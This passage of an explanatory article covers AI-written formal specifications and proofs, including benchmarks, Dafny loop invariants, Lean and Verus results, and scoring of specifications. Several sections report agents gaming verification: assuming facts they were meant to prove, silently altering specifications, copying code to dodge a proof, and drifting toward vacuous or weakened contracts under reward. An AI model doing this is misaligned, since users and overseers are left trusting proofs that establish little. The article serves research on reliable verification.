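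The language models of 2025 scored between 80% and 100% for conformance on the lock, but did much worse on Etcd, a data store whose servers use a protocol called Raft to agree on the order of changes. Only Claude Sonnet 4 produced an Etcd model good enough to test for conformance, scoring 7.69%, or 15.38% when it translated the code statement by statement. Across the systems, the language models violated 8.3% of *safety* properties, which rule out bad states, and 41.9% of *liveness* properties, which require something to happen eventually. For example, a shop that never sells a book satisfies `NeverNegative` but not the rule that a waiting customer is eventually served.

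The team reran the benchmark with newer language models and described the results in an article for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers. Syntax scores were close to 100%, but scores averaged about 46% on conformance and about 41% on invariants. Scores varied widely between language models. On invariants, the weakest scored 16% and Gemini 3.1 scored 81%.

The 46% does not show an improvement over Etcd's 7.69%, because it is an average across eleven systems, while the 7.69% covers a single hard one. The newer test also checks each step of a trace separately, which shows exactly which action is wrong. It still depends on what the program did during recording. One action of a lock never occurred in a trace, so the test could not assess it.

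The team had earlier asked Claude to model Etcd's code. The result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the specification in the appendix of the Raft paper, with little specific to Etcd. Such a model may describe Raft well, but checking it reveals little about whether Etcd's programmers made a mistake.

Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, had subtler errors of the same kind. When a ZooKeeper server changes its vote in an election, the new vote replaces the old one. The model kept both, as textbook models often do, so it could count votes that the real system had discarded and reach states that the real code never reaches. It also refused messages from a later election round, while the real code moves to the later round and then processes the message. The model therefore excluded states that the code reaches in every election.

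These scores measure how well a language model describes existing code. SysMoBench doesn't test whether an agent can write code that follows a given model, which is what a team needs if it models a design first and then has an agent implement it.

Feedback from the running code helps a lot. Cheng and colleagues found that, on five other systems, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached 70% conformance by itself and 75% with the standard TLA+ tools. Specula, using the same language model, reached 100%. The standard tools added little because the agent already knew the language and mainly lacked information about how the program behaved. The Specula and SysMoBench teams overlap, so the researchers were partly evaluating their own system on their own benchmark.

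The bugs are more independent evidence. Specula found 249 in 48 systems. The researchers had reported 89 of them, and the systems' developers had confirmed 68. One was a deadlock that had gone unnoticed for at least five years in a library supplied with the GCC compiler. A typical run cost $57 and took under four hours, whereas experts had needed months to write such models by hand.

Specula's first drafts were often wrong. Of the violations Specula tried to reproduce in the real program, 47.5% were real bugs. Evidence from the program ruled out another 48.8%, which usually led to a repair of the model or the invariant. Specula drew its invariants largely from the existing system. Most cited its code and comments, and about three-quarters cited bug reports, code changes under discussion or security advisories. For MongoDB, a database, Specula learned from the revision history that the developers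 had deliberately given up one of Raft's guarantees to save time. As with the agent that tested Python packages, this source of rules is missing for newly generated code.

### When a new language is worth building

Most developers will never need to design a language, because they can use an existing one or do without. The cost is easiest to justify when many separate pieces of software need the same kind of description. Let F be the cost of building the language and its tools, h the cost of handling one case without it (including the expected cost of mistakes), and d the cost with it. After n cases, the language has paid for itself if

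n(h − d) > F

If the tools take 100 weeks to build and each case saves two weeks, the team breaks even at the fiftieth case. Maintenance adds to F, so a domain that changes slowly is also better. Message formats meet these conditions. There are many of them, published standards keep them stable, and the same few mistakes recur in hand-written parsers. Access rules are similar. A shop's refund policy is a poor candidate, because there is only one and the owner may change it next month.

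The language also has to stay narrow enough for a solver to compare two descriptions. Otherwise the author may as well use Dafny or another general verification language.

AI reduces some of this work. An agent can help write a compiler, and can write descriptions in the language for people who never learn it. But a mistake in the compiler can affect every program that depends on it, so the compiler needs much more careful checking than any one of those programs. Models also have few examples of a new language to learn from. GPT-4 had a manual of about 2,000 lines for the language 3D, and 3D's similarity to C helped, but it still needed an average of 14 rounds of syntax corrections for DCCP, a transport protocol.

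Good tools take time as well. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of TLA+, whose syntax checker is 30 years old. If a beginner writes `=` where a definition needs `==`, the checker still reports only that it was expecting "==== or more Module body". Claude 3.7 was good at fixing such errors, but it had decades of TLA+ to learn from. A team that invented its language last month would have to write the examples and error messages itself.

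## Complete functional specifications checked by proof

A general verification language such as Dafny can fully describe a function that finds the largest number in a list, which 3D and Cedar are too narrow to do. The developer writes the program and its contract in one file for the verifier to check.

### Proving a loop correct

The function `largest` looks like this in Dafny:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (best: int)
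  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= best
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == best
{
  best := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= best
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == best
  {
    if a[i] > best { best := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

`requires` marks the precondition, `ensures` marks a postcondition, and `==>` means "implies". The two postconditions are the same as in the Python version. For [3,9,4], 1,000 satisfies the first and 3 satisfies the second, but only 9 satisfies both. The contract has no `modifies` clause, so the method cannot change the caller's array.

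Together, the invariants state that `best` is the largest of the first i elements. Let n be the length of the array, and write I(i, best) for the three invariants combined. The three steps of the earlier proof then become three facts for the verifier to prove:

- At the start: if n > 0, then I(1, a[0]).
- At each step: if I(i, best) and i < n, then I(i + 1, max(best, a[i])).
- At the exit: if I(i, best) and i ≥ n, then both postconditions hold.

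The proof of the step has two cases. If a[i] is greater than `best`, it becomes the new `best`, and it is also greater than every earlier element. Otherwise `best` stays the same, and a[i] is no larger than `best`. The proof of the exit needs the invariant that i is never more than n. Since the loop exits only when i ≥ n, i must then equal n, so the other invariants cover the whole array.

To check each of these facts, Dafny has its SMT solver look for a case where the conditions are true and the conclusion is false. If the solver shows that no such case exists, the fact holds. If a model had written `i := i + 2`, the function would take [3,4,9], compare 3 with 4, skip the 9 and return 4. The proof of the step would fail because no invariant limits the size of the skipped element.

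A proof can also fail when the program is right. If the developer deletes the last invariant, the function still returns the correct number, but Dafny can no longer prove that this number is in the array. The solver's only information about the loop comes from the invariants. Finding invariants that are strong enough is often the hardest part of the work.

The verifier also has to prove that the loop ends. A program that runs forever never returns a wrong result, so without this proof it would satisfy any postcondition. Here n − i falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero, and Dafny infers this automatically.

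### What people still have to trust

The proof removes the need to trust the code of `Largest`, but not the need to trust the verifier. Dafny and its solver are large programs that may have bugs. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, point out that when Verus accepts a program, nobody can re-check the solver's verdict outside Verus. By contrast, a Lean proof is a file that anyone can re-check.

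Lean checks each finished proof with a small piece of code called the kernel. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a small checker, so it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

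Proof languages also let an author skip steps. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and in Verus, `assume` makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. Both are useful in a draft but must be gone from the finished proof. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) accepts only proofs that depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and rejects any that bypass the kernel. Such rules matter when an agent writes the proof. In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), Spiwack reports catching his agent assuming facts it was supposed to prove.

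The proof may also be about a different version of the program than the one that runs. Serbanuta and colleagues work at Asymptotic, a company whose tool, Rust-Prover, translates Rust code into Lean and proves theorems about the translation. To check the translation, they ran Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and got the same output as the Rust programs every time. These tests are good evidence that the translation is accurate, but they don't prove it. A compiler also has to turn the Rust code into machine instructions, and a compiler bug could make a proven program return the wrong answer.

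A proof also depends on assumptions about the machine and the people using it. A proof about `Largest` assumes that the computer's memory returns whatever the program stored there. Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, warns in the business magazine Inc. Russia that proof doesn't protect against hardware faults or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more faults in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson sells a competing method, but his examples of what a proof leaves out are correct.

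Finally, the precondition has to hold. Dafny accepts a call to `Largest` from Dafny code only if it can prove that the array isn't empty. It doesn't check calls from Python to the compiled version, and if one of those passes an empty array, the contract guarantees nothing about what happens.

### Is a complete specification just another program?

A common objection is that a complete specification is just another program. If it determines the acceptable results for every input, it must describe everything the program does. It would then be about as long, its author would make about as many mistakes, and the proof would show only that two programs agree.

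A complete specification can be much shorter than the code it describes. Two lines specify the result of sorting integers, while a fast implementation can take hundreds. The implementation may detect stretches that are already in order, switch methods for short lists and manage temporary memory. None of this changes what it means for a list to be sorted, so a developer can replace the whole implementation without changing the specification.

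Spiwack's experiment used another program of this kind, a SAT solver. Its input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The solver must find values that make the formula true or report that none exist, and this requirement is nearly the whole specification. Spiwack wrote the specifications and had an agent write the program and the proofs in Rocq.

The main invariant took about 50 lines, however, and Spiwack at first left parts of it out. This supports the objection less than it seems to, because a mistake in an invariant is much less dangerous than one in a postcondition. A wrong invariant makes the proof fail, so someone has to fix it, but it can't make the verifier accept a program that violates the postcondition. Mistakes in the rest of the proof can't do that either, so the proof's length doesn't add to what a reviewer must get right.

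A compiler is a harder case. Its main requirement, that the compiled program may do only what the original program allows, also fits in one sentence and stays the same when developers add optimisations. But somebody has to define what every construct in the original language means and what every processor instruction does. Those definitions are long, and a mistake in them could make the proof worthless.

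They still differ from a compiler. They describe what each construct does but not how to make the result fast, and people can test them separately and use them in other tools. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

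Sometimes the specification really is another program. One problem in the set that Serbanuta and colleagues used is to reverse the digits of a 32-bit number, and return 0 if the result doesn't fit. The program removes the last digit of the input and adds it to the result until no digits are left. For 123, it goes through these states:

| Digits left | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
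| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The specification defines the right answer with a function that goes through the same four states as the program. It differs mainly in that it calls itself instead of looping and uses numbers of unlimited size, so it can't overflow along the way. The loop invariant is that continuing from the current state gives the expected answer. This proof is useful against overflow, but less so against a misunderstanding of the problem, which would probably affect both the specification and the program. A developer could have written a specification less like the program, such as a rule that the result's digits, read backwards, must match the input's digits with any trailing zeros removed.

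The objection is most convincing for user interfaces. The request for a photo organiser included the phrase "tile-like interface", and no short sentence can specify which designs the user would accept. A complete specification would have to cover the size and position of every tile at every screen width, and what happens while someone drags a photo. It would then be the design itself, and about as long as the code. The user may also not know what they want until they have seen a version. Even in Spiwack's small project, the parser and the command line had no real specification. A team can still prove that an interface follows individual rules, such as never deleting a photo without first prompting the user.

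Even short specifications can be wrong. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 beginner-level programming problems with specifications that people wrote in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports errors in 80 of them, and the benchmark's creators agreed with every finding. In 15 problems, the specification had "P and Q" where it should have had "if P, then Q". For example, a specification might need to say "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element". If it instead says "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element", it is false for an empty list whatever the function returns.

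But a proof can still be useful. Unless one model writes both the specification and the program, the two are likely to contain different mistakes, and the proof will often fail where they disagree.

### What AI systems can prove

The classic example of how much work proof takes is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and 435 lines of C per person per year. At that rate, one person would need more than two years to verify the thousand lines that an agent can change in a single operation.

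Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, measured how much of this work models could do. They collected 1,006 problems from two programming-contest sites. Each has an English description, a Verus specification that experts reviewed, a Rust program that the site accepted, and a proof. One problem, for example, is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Of the ten models they tested in May 2026, GPT-5.5 did best:

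| Task, with one attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the English description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from the English description | 57.16% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.82% |
| Do all three from the English description | 6.76% |

Serbanuta and colleagues quote 5.29% for the last task, a figure from an earlier version of the benchmark. Multiplying the first three rates gives 7.7%, close to the measured 6.76%. If GPT-5.5 could have proved everything, the same calculation would give about 56%, and nearly all the remaining failures would come from the specifications.

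By October 2026, proof was no longer the obstacle on these problems. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the specifications and programs from the 1,007 problems in the version they used. These became 1,325 theorems in Lean, and the model proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792.

The jump from 13.82% to 100% is partly due to easier test conditions. Xie and colleagues gave each model one attempt, while Asymptotic's agents could submit a proof up to 40 times and run Lean as often as they liked between submissions. The agents also had worked examples and could consult proofs that Lean had already accepted.

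To separate these effects, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest proofs. It succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten attempts. So the newer model was better even with one attempt, but reading the error messages and trying again made the larger difference. The published Verus proofs may have been in the model's training data. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before, so in the main run the model could at most have remembered useful ideas from the Verus versions.

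Cheaper models can do this too. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved eight at its lowest effort setting and all ten at every higher setting. The older Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts.

A company got these results with its own product, but they are easier to trust than most such claims because Lean checked the proofs. The larger limitation is that the specifications already existed. Serbanuta and colleagues write that they don't yet know how well the results will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

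CLEVER tests that missing step. The model reads an English description and writes a specification, then has to prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. It also writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, which used earlier models and a limit of ten minutes, the best systems completed one problem out of 161. Sosso and colleagues repeated the test with three coding agents and also counted success in a second way:

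| What counts as success | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification equivalent to the reference, program proved against the reference | 59 of 161 | 56 of 161 | 35 of 161 |
| Program proved against the agent's own valid specification | 151 of 157 | 142 of 157 | 118 of 157 |

Claude's 59 includes an extra run in which it could propose several specifications. The second row excludes four problems that are impossible because of faults in the benchmark. One of the four depends on the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

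The gap between the rows comes largely from the faulty references. In 13 other problems, the reference was sound but the English had another reasonable reading, so the agent's specification differed from the reference but wasn't wrong. CLEVER's own score therefore understates what the agents could do. The higher score may overstate it, because a specification counted as "valid" if the agent that wrote it judged it a fair reading of the English. The researchers inspected Claude's work and found its judgements reliable, but nobody outside the project confirmed them.

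Both benchmarks consist of short, self-contained functions, and there is less evidence about larger programs. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, after a similar project had taken three people five months. The researcher who built the tool has since joined &Truth, a start-up that sells automated verification.

Spiwack's experience was less encouraging. Producing a SAT solver and its proof with AI took him much less time than writing both by hand would have, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program by hand without a proof. By his rough estimate, the proofs cost a hundred times as much to generate as the program. A cheaper model gave "disastrous" results, unlike Haiku 5.5 on contest problems. He spent much of his time getting the specifications and the long invariant right, which is largely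 unnecessary for contest problems because they come with specifications.

His is one small project, but the result is still better than in 2025. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from that year, an expert had Claude Code write Lean for an old research paper and judged that it was "way slower" than doing the work by hand.

Even a complete functional specification leaves out how the program gets its results. A SAT solver that tries every combination of values is correct, but with 50 variables it may have to try 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. Spiwack found that his agent would make the algorithm worse if this made a proof easier, so he still had to read the code, which reduces one of the main benefits of a proof.

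### Proving that open-source libraries don't crash

A team can avoid writing a complete specification by proving only the properties it cares about most. In October 2026, Anthropic published the largest example so far of AI-written proofs about existing software. Working with the verification company Theorem, it had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from fuzz tests. The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs open-source code on generated inputs to look for crashes. Each fuzz test has an *entry point*, a small function that passes the generated bytes to part of a library, such as an image decoder. Somebody has therefore already decided which code to run and what counts as a failure. Claude turned each test into a statement about all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry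 Points* (2026) describes the property, which amounts to this:

for every input b smaller than 64 MB, run(b) exits normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error, such as when the C program copied 197 bytes too many from memory. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

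The proofs cover compiled code for RISC-V, an open processor design, rather than the source code that developers write. They therefore don't depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly. But most laptops and servers use other kinds of processor, so they run a different compiled version from the one Claude analysed.

Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. EconoTimes counts 239 entry points across the 123 libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title, an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point. That average is nearly four times the length of the entire seL4 proof, which establishes a far stronger property. We can infer little about difficulty from this comparison, because people wrote the seL4 proof by hand, whereas Claude generated these proofs and nobody needs to read them.

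РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the number of hidden bugs that Claude found in the hundreds. They include:

- a counter that could drop below zero and cause a decompression program to write outside its memory;
- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory;
- a read outside the permitted memory that depends on the order of operations on open files;
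- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files;
- a logic error that allowed a program to get around a restriction on loading files.

Fuzzers would be unlikely to find the fault in the image decoder, because they usually try small inputs so that they can run more of them. A proof must cover the largest permitted input as well as the smallest. When Claude found a bug, it could also repair the code and prove the repaired version correct.

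Anthropic proved selected security properties, not complete functional correctness, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could still pass. Even the guarantee against crashes applies only to the entry points, inputs and assumptions in each proof. РБК-Україна reports that the method covers only programs that run one thread at a time, have all their library code built in, and run in a simplified model of Linux. These limits would exclude a server that handles two customers at once.

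The restriction to crashes comes from the tests rather than the method. Since the property also rules out failed assertions, a developer could add an assertion that compresses the input, decompresses it and requires the result to equal the original. A proof would then establish something useful about what the library does. But each such assertion requires someone to decide what the library should do, and the original fuzz tests mostly didn't require that decision.

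Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to reduce the cost considerably. It has chosen a good starting point, because thousands of programs can share a library and "does not crash" means the same for all of them, so the specifications can be automated as well as the proofs. Specifications for the rules of a particular shop can't be automated this way.

### When the code or the prover changes

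Software changes constantly, and a proof applies only to the version it was written for. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has verified a cryptographic library but has to update it cautiously because the audits take so long.

A change can break a proof even when the code remains correct. Suppose a developer rewrites `Largest` to scan the array from end to beginning. The contract stays the same and the function still returns the right number. But the old invariants describe the first i elements, while the new loop starts with the last ones, so the developer has to rewrite the invariants. In a larger program, Spiwack notes, a small change to a data type can affect many proofs in different files.

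A proof can also break when nobody has changed the code. An SMT solver uses rules of thumb to choose which reasoning steps to try, and it stops at a time limit. A new version of the solver may try the steps in a different order and run out of time on a fact that the old version proved easily. The fact is still true, but the team no longer has a proof that the current tools accept.

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes such a case. Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a language for verified software. Seven years earlier, he had proved some code for copying data safely in memory, but the proof no longer passed with the latest prover. He knew how to repair it but expected the work to take several days. With a few hints from him, an agent repaired it in about an hour. He then asked the agent to make the proof easier to check,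 and it cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120.

This is a vendor's account of a single, unusually favourable case. Ochem knew that the code was correct, and the code already contained assertions explaining why. Most of the hour went on running the prover rather than on the agent's reasoning. A program whose behaviour had changed would have been a harder test. Still, the account fits Spiwack's experience. He was sceptical of having agents write whole programs this way, but found them effective at repairing proofs after a change. When a proof needed an extra fact from another file, the agent went to that file and added it, a task people find tedious.

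An agent making repairs can also change what it is proving. In Spiwack's project, the agent sometimes altered his specifications, and once it copied the entire program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was correct. The verifier accepts a weaker postcondition, and one changed line is easy to overlook among thousands of lines of new proof. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place, where any change is easy to see.

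Rust-Prover enforces a similar rule automatically. It accepts a proof only if the theorem's statement is byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent received. An agent that believes a theorem is false can return it with an explanation, but can't edit it. This works as long as the requirements stay the same. If the shop decides that two orders from the same customer no longer count as duplicates, the statement has to change, and someone who understands the shop has to approve the new one.

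## Whether the specification says what the user meant

When a shop changes what counts as a duplicate order, a verifier can check the program against the new specification, but only the shop's owner can confirm that the specification is right. A tool can still find evidence that the specification is wrong, for example by showing that it allows a result the owner has already rejected.

Models now write specifications too, and Lahiri asks how to measure whether those specifications are good enough. He had proposed a measure two years earlier.

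### Scoring a specification with tests

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, scores a specification using only tests, without a program. Let T be a set of tests (x, y), where y is a correct output for the input x. Let φ(x, y) be true when the specification accepts y as an output for x. The specification is sound on these tests if

φ(x, y) is true for every (x, y) in T

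Next, change each correct output into several wrong ones, and let M be the set of resulting pairs (x, y′). The completeness score is the share of them that the specification rejects:

completeness = |{(x, y′) ∈ M : φ(x, y′) is false}| / |M|

A developer needs to measure both soundness and the score, because a specification that accepts everything is sound but scores 0, while one that rejects everything scores 1 but is unsound.

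Lahiri's main example is a request to find the elements that two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification that amounts to this:

```
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)  # nothing extra
assert len(result) == len(set(result))         # no repeats
```

The researchers who built the dataset had read this specification and given it the label "strong", the best of three. But it works in only one direction. Every element of the result must be in both lists, but an element in both lists need not be in the result. A third line makes it two-way:

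```
assert all(x in result for x in a if x in b)   # nothing missing
```

For the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct output is [2,3]. The table shows how each version treats it and four wrong outputs.

| Output | One-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] | accepts | accepts |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [2,3,4] | rejects, because 4 is not in the first list | rejects |
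| [2,2,3] | rejects, because 2 is repeated | rejects |

Both versions are sound on this test. The one-way version has a completeness score of 2/4 and the two-way version 4/4. On Lahiri's own tests, the one-way version scored 0.6.

The score depends on which wrong outputs are chosen. If the only ones had been [2,3] with extra numbers added, the one-way version would have scored 1. The chosen outputs must also actually be wrong. The request doesn't mention order, so [3,2] is as correct as [2,3], and counting it as wrong would lower the two-way version's score even though that version is right to accept it.

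Lahiri applied the method to 64 specifications, and the scores mostly agreed with the human labels. Lahiri also found from the scores that two more "strong" specifications were too weak. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For the list [1,5], an answer of 1,000 would satisfy it.

GPT-4's specification for "remove duplicates" was one of the faulty ones. It required keeping one copy of each value, while the dataset's tests required removing all copies of any repeated value. The program matched the specification, and a single test showed that both followed the wrong reading.

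In a few cases the error was in the test rather than the specification. For example, someone copying the tests into Dafny had entered the cube of 5 as 25. A failed soundness check therefore shows that a specification and a test conflict, and someone still has to find out which one to correct.

### Proofs with little to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, studied a pipeline that uses Dafny as an intermediate language. A model reads a request in English and writes a Dafny program, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. The user may never see the Dafny program. The researchers reproduced another team's 2025 pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, and ran it ten times on each of HumanEval's 164 problems.

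Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Another 3.4% had one that didn't refer to any definition in the separate specification, and the remaining 1.9% had one that did. When a program has no postcondition, Dafny still proves that its loops end and that it never reads outside an array. But if the task is to find the largest number in a list, Dafny would accept a program that always returns 0.

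The result is weak evidence of whether Claude can write postconditions, because nobody asked it to. The worked example in the prompt, taken from the original pipeline, had no postcondition, and the model followed it. The example did contain expected results, but Dafny assumes these hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

The 1.9% is also weaker evidence than the 94.7%, because the researchers searched each postcondition for a name defined in the specification file. A function that doubles a number could have the exact postcondition `r == 2 * x` and fail this search, so Vempaty and colleagues caution that failing it doesn't prove a specification is vacuous. A postcondition could also pass the search by naming a condition that is always true.

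Most of the programs were right anyway, with about 93% of the attempts passing HumanEval's basic tests. But the fact that they were "verified" was little reason to trust them, because the proofs established almost nothing about whether their answers were correct.

In the researchers' own pipeline, every verified program has a postcondition that refers to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. The researchers did not determine how often each was the cause.

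Programs that behave correctly often come with contracts that don't require them to. In the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed a direct check of their contracts. To pass, a contract needed a precondition that matched a reference and a postcondition that accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones.

A verifier can detect a completely vacuous contract on its own by proving that the precondition is always false or the postcondition is always true. In *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Verus could prove this for only 104 of 7,081 contracts that had already passed verification. Contracts that omit one condition are harder to spot. In one task, a function returns the shortest list in a collection. The generated contract required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to be in the collection.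 If the collection contains [1,2] and [3], the contract allows [9].

### Specifications that change the request

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models translate 581 programming-contest problems from English into Verus preconditions and postconditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since appeared, so these rates are probably out of date.

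The kinds of mistake are likely to last longer. The researchers illustrate them with a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns -1 if the number isn't there.

| Fault in the specification | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | [10,20,20,20,30] | a program may do anything with this valid list |
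| The precondition doesn't require the list to be sorted | [3,2,3] | a correct program may fail verification on a list it was never meant to handle |
| The postcondition doesn't allow -1 | looking for 24 in [10,20,20,20,30] | the specification rejects the correct answer |
| The postcondition allows any position that holds the number | looking for 20 in the same list | the specification accepts 3, although the first position is 1 |

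Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write Python programs for 187 problems it had specified wrongly, and it solved 153. The model may be able to compute the answer to a problem and still leave out a condition when it describes that answer.

Mathematicians have the same difficulty when they use a model to translate a theorem into Lean. Lean checks that the statement is well formed, but not that it matches the theorem in the textbook. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave 227 university-level statements to an agent built on GPT-5.2. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% both passed Lean and convinced two model judges that the meaning was unchanged. People reviewed all 67 translations that Lean accepted but the judges did not, and a majority confirmed that 54 were wrong. Therefore, at least 23.8% of the 227 statements had a translation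 that Lean accepted but that changed the meaning.

One of these shows how a library's convention can change a claim. The textbook statement was that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of such a matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets both conditions, because zero times zero is zero and the "inverse" of zero is zero. But it doesn't contain the identity, so the translated statement is false.

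The newest models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. Two other reviews by models attributed only four of the 54 rejections to mistakes in translation and most of the rest to the judge. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, translating a standard theorem no longer seems to be the main difficulty. A shop's rules are harder because a phrase like "remove duplicates" lacks the fixed meaning of "contains the identity matrix".

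### Why rewarding proofs can weaken the statement

A translator that turns a user's statements into a formal specification should preserve the mistakes in them as well as what is correct. If a shop owner's rules contradict each other and the translator resolves the contradiction without saying so, the owner won't learn about a problem they need to know about. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems preserve mistakes, using 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems. A model altered each step to make it false, and eight AI systems then translated the original and altered steps into Lean. If a prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had probably changed the step's meaning. The researchers call this *silent correction*.

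In one step of a problem where 3ˣ = 5, the researchers changed a 45 to 51, making the step false. A translator called Kimina then declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible hypothesis, so the false claim became provable. Kimina had correctly declared x to be a real number when it translated the original step.

A specification can also miss what the user meant because its precondition excludes the inputs the user cares about. Suppose a model specifies "remove duplicates" with the precondition that the list contains no repeated numbers. This excludes every list that has duplicates to remove, so a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies both of Lahiri's conditions, "nothing extra" and "nothing missing", and keeps the order. A test for vacuity would not catch this, because many lists satisfy the precondition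 and the postcondition is not always true.

Cornish and colleagues tested four specialised translators. All four made many silent corrections, and those that were best at translating correct steps made the most. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made far fewer. The researchers suggest that the specialised systems learned to make these corrections from training that favours provable statements. This is plausible, but the general models were also much larger, so the experiment doesn't show whether training caused the difference.

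Suppose a model earns one point in training each time a verifier accepts its contract and program. For the common-elements task, it can prove a program against the two-way contract 40% of the time and against the weaker, one-way contract 90% of the time. The one-way contract earns 0.9 points on average and the two-way contract 0.4, so training makes the one-way contract more frequent, even if the model doesn't intend to cheat.

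Multiplying the reward by the completeness score isn't enough. The one-way contract scores 0.5 on the four wrong outputs above, so it would earn 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 points, slightly more than 0.4. If contracts earn points only when they accept every correct output and reject every wrong one, the one-way contract earns nothing. The model may then learn to write contracts that fit the outputs used for scoring, as it can fit code to visible tests, so the trainer should keep those outputs hidden.

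An agent faces similar pressure without any training if it keeps revising a statement until a tool accepts it. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with and without error messages from Lean. With the messages, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that the judges also accepted rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and were rejected by the judges grew too, from 9 to 76. Among runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably took more steps, which may explain part of the difference.

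Comparing tools by how many programs pass a verifier can also reward weak contracts. Wang and colleagues compared StarVerus with a version of AutoVerus adapted to write contracts as well as proofs, using GPT-4o for both. With AutoVerus, 77.0% of programs passed the verifier, compared with 73.4% for StarVerus. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

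### Can people review a formal specification?

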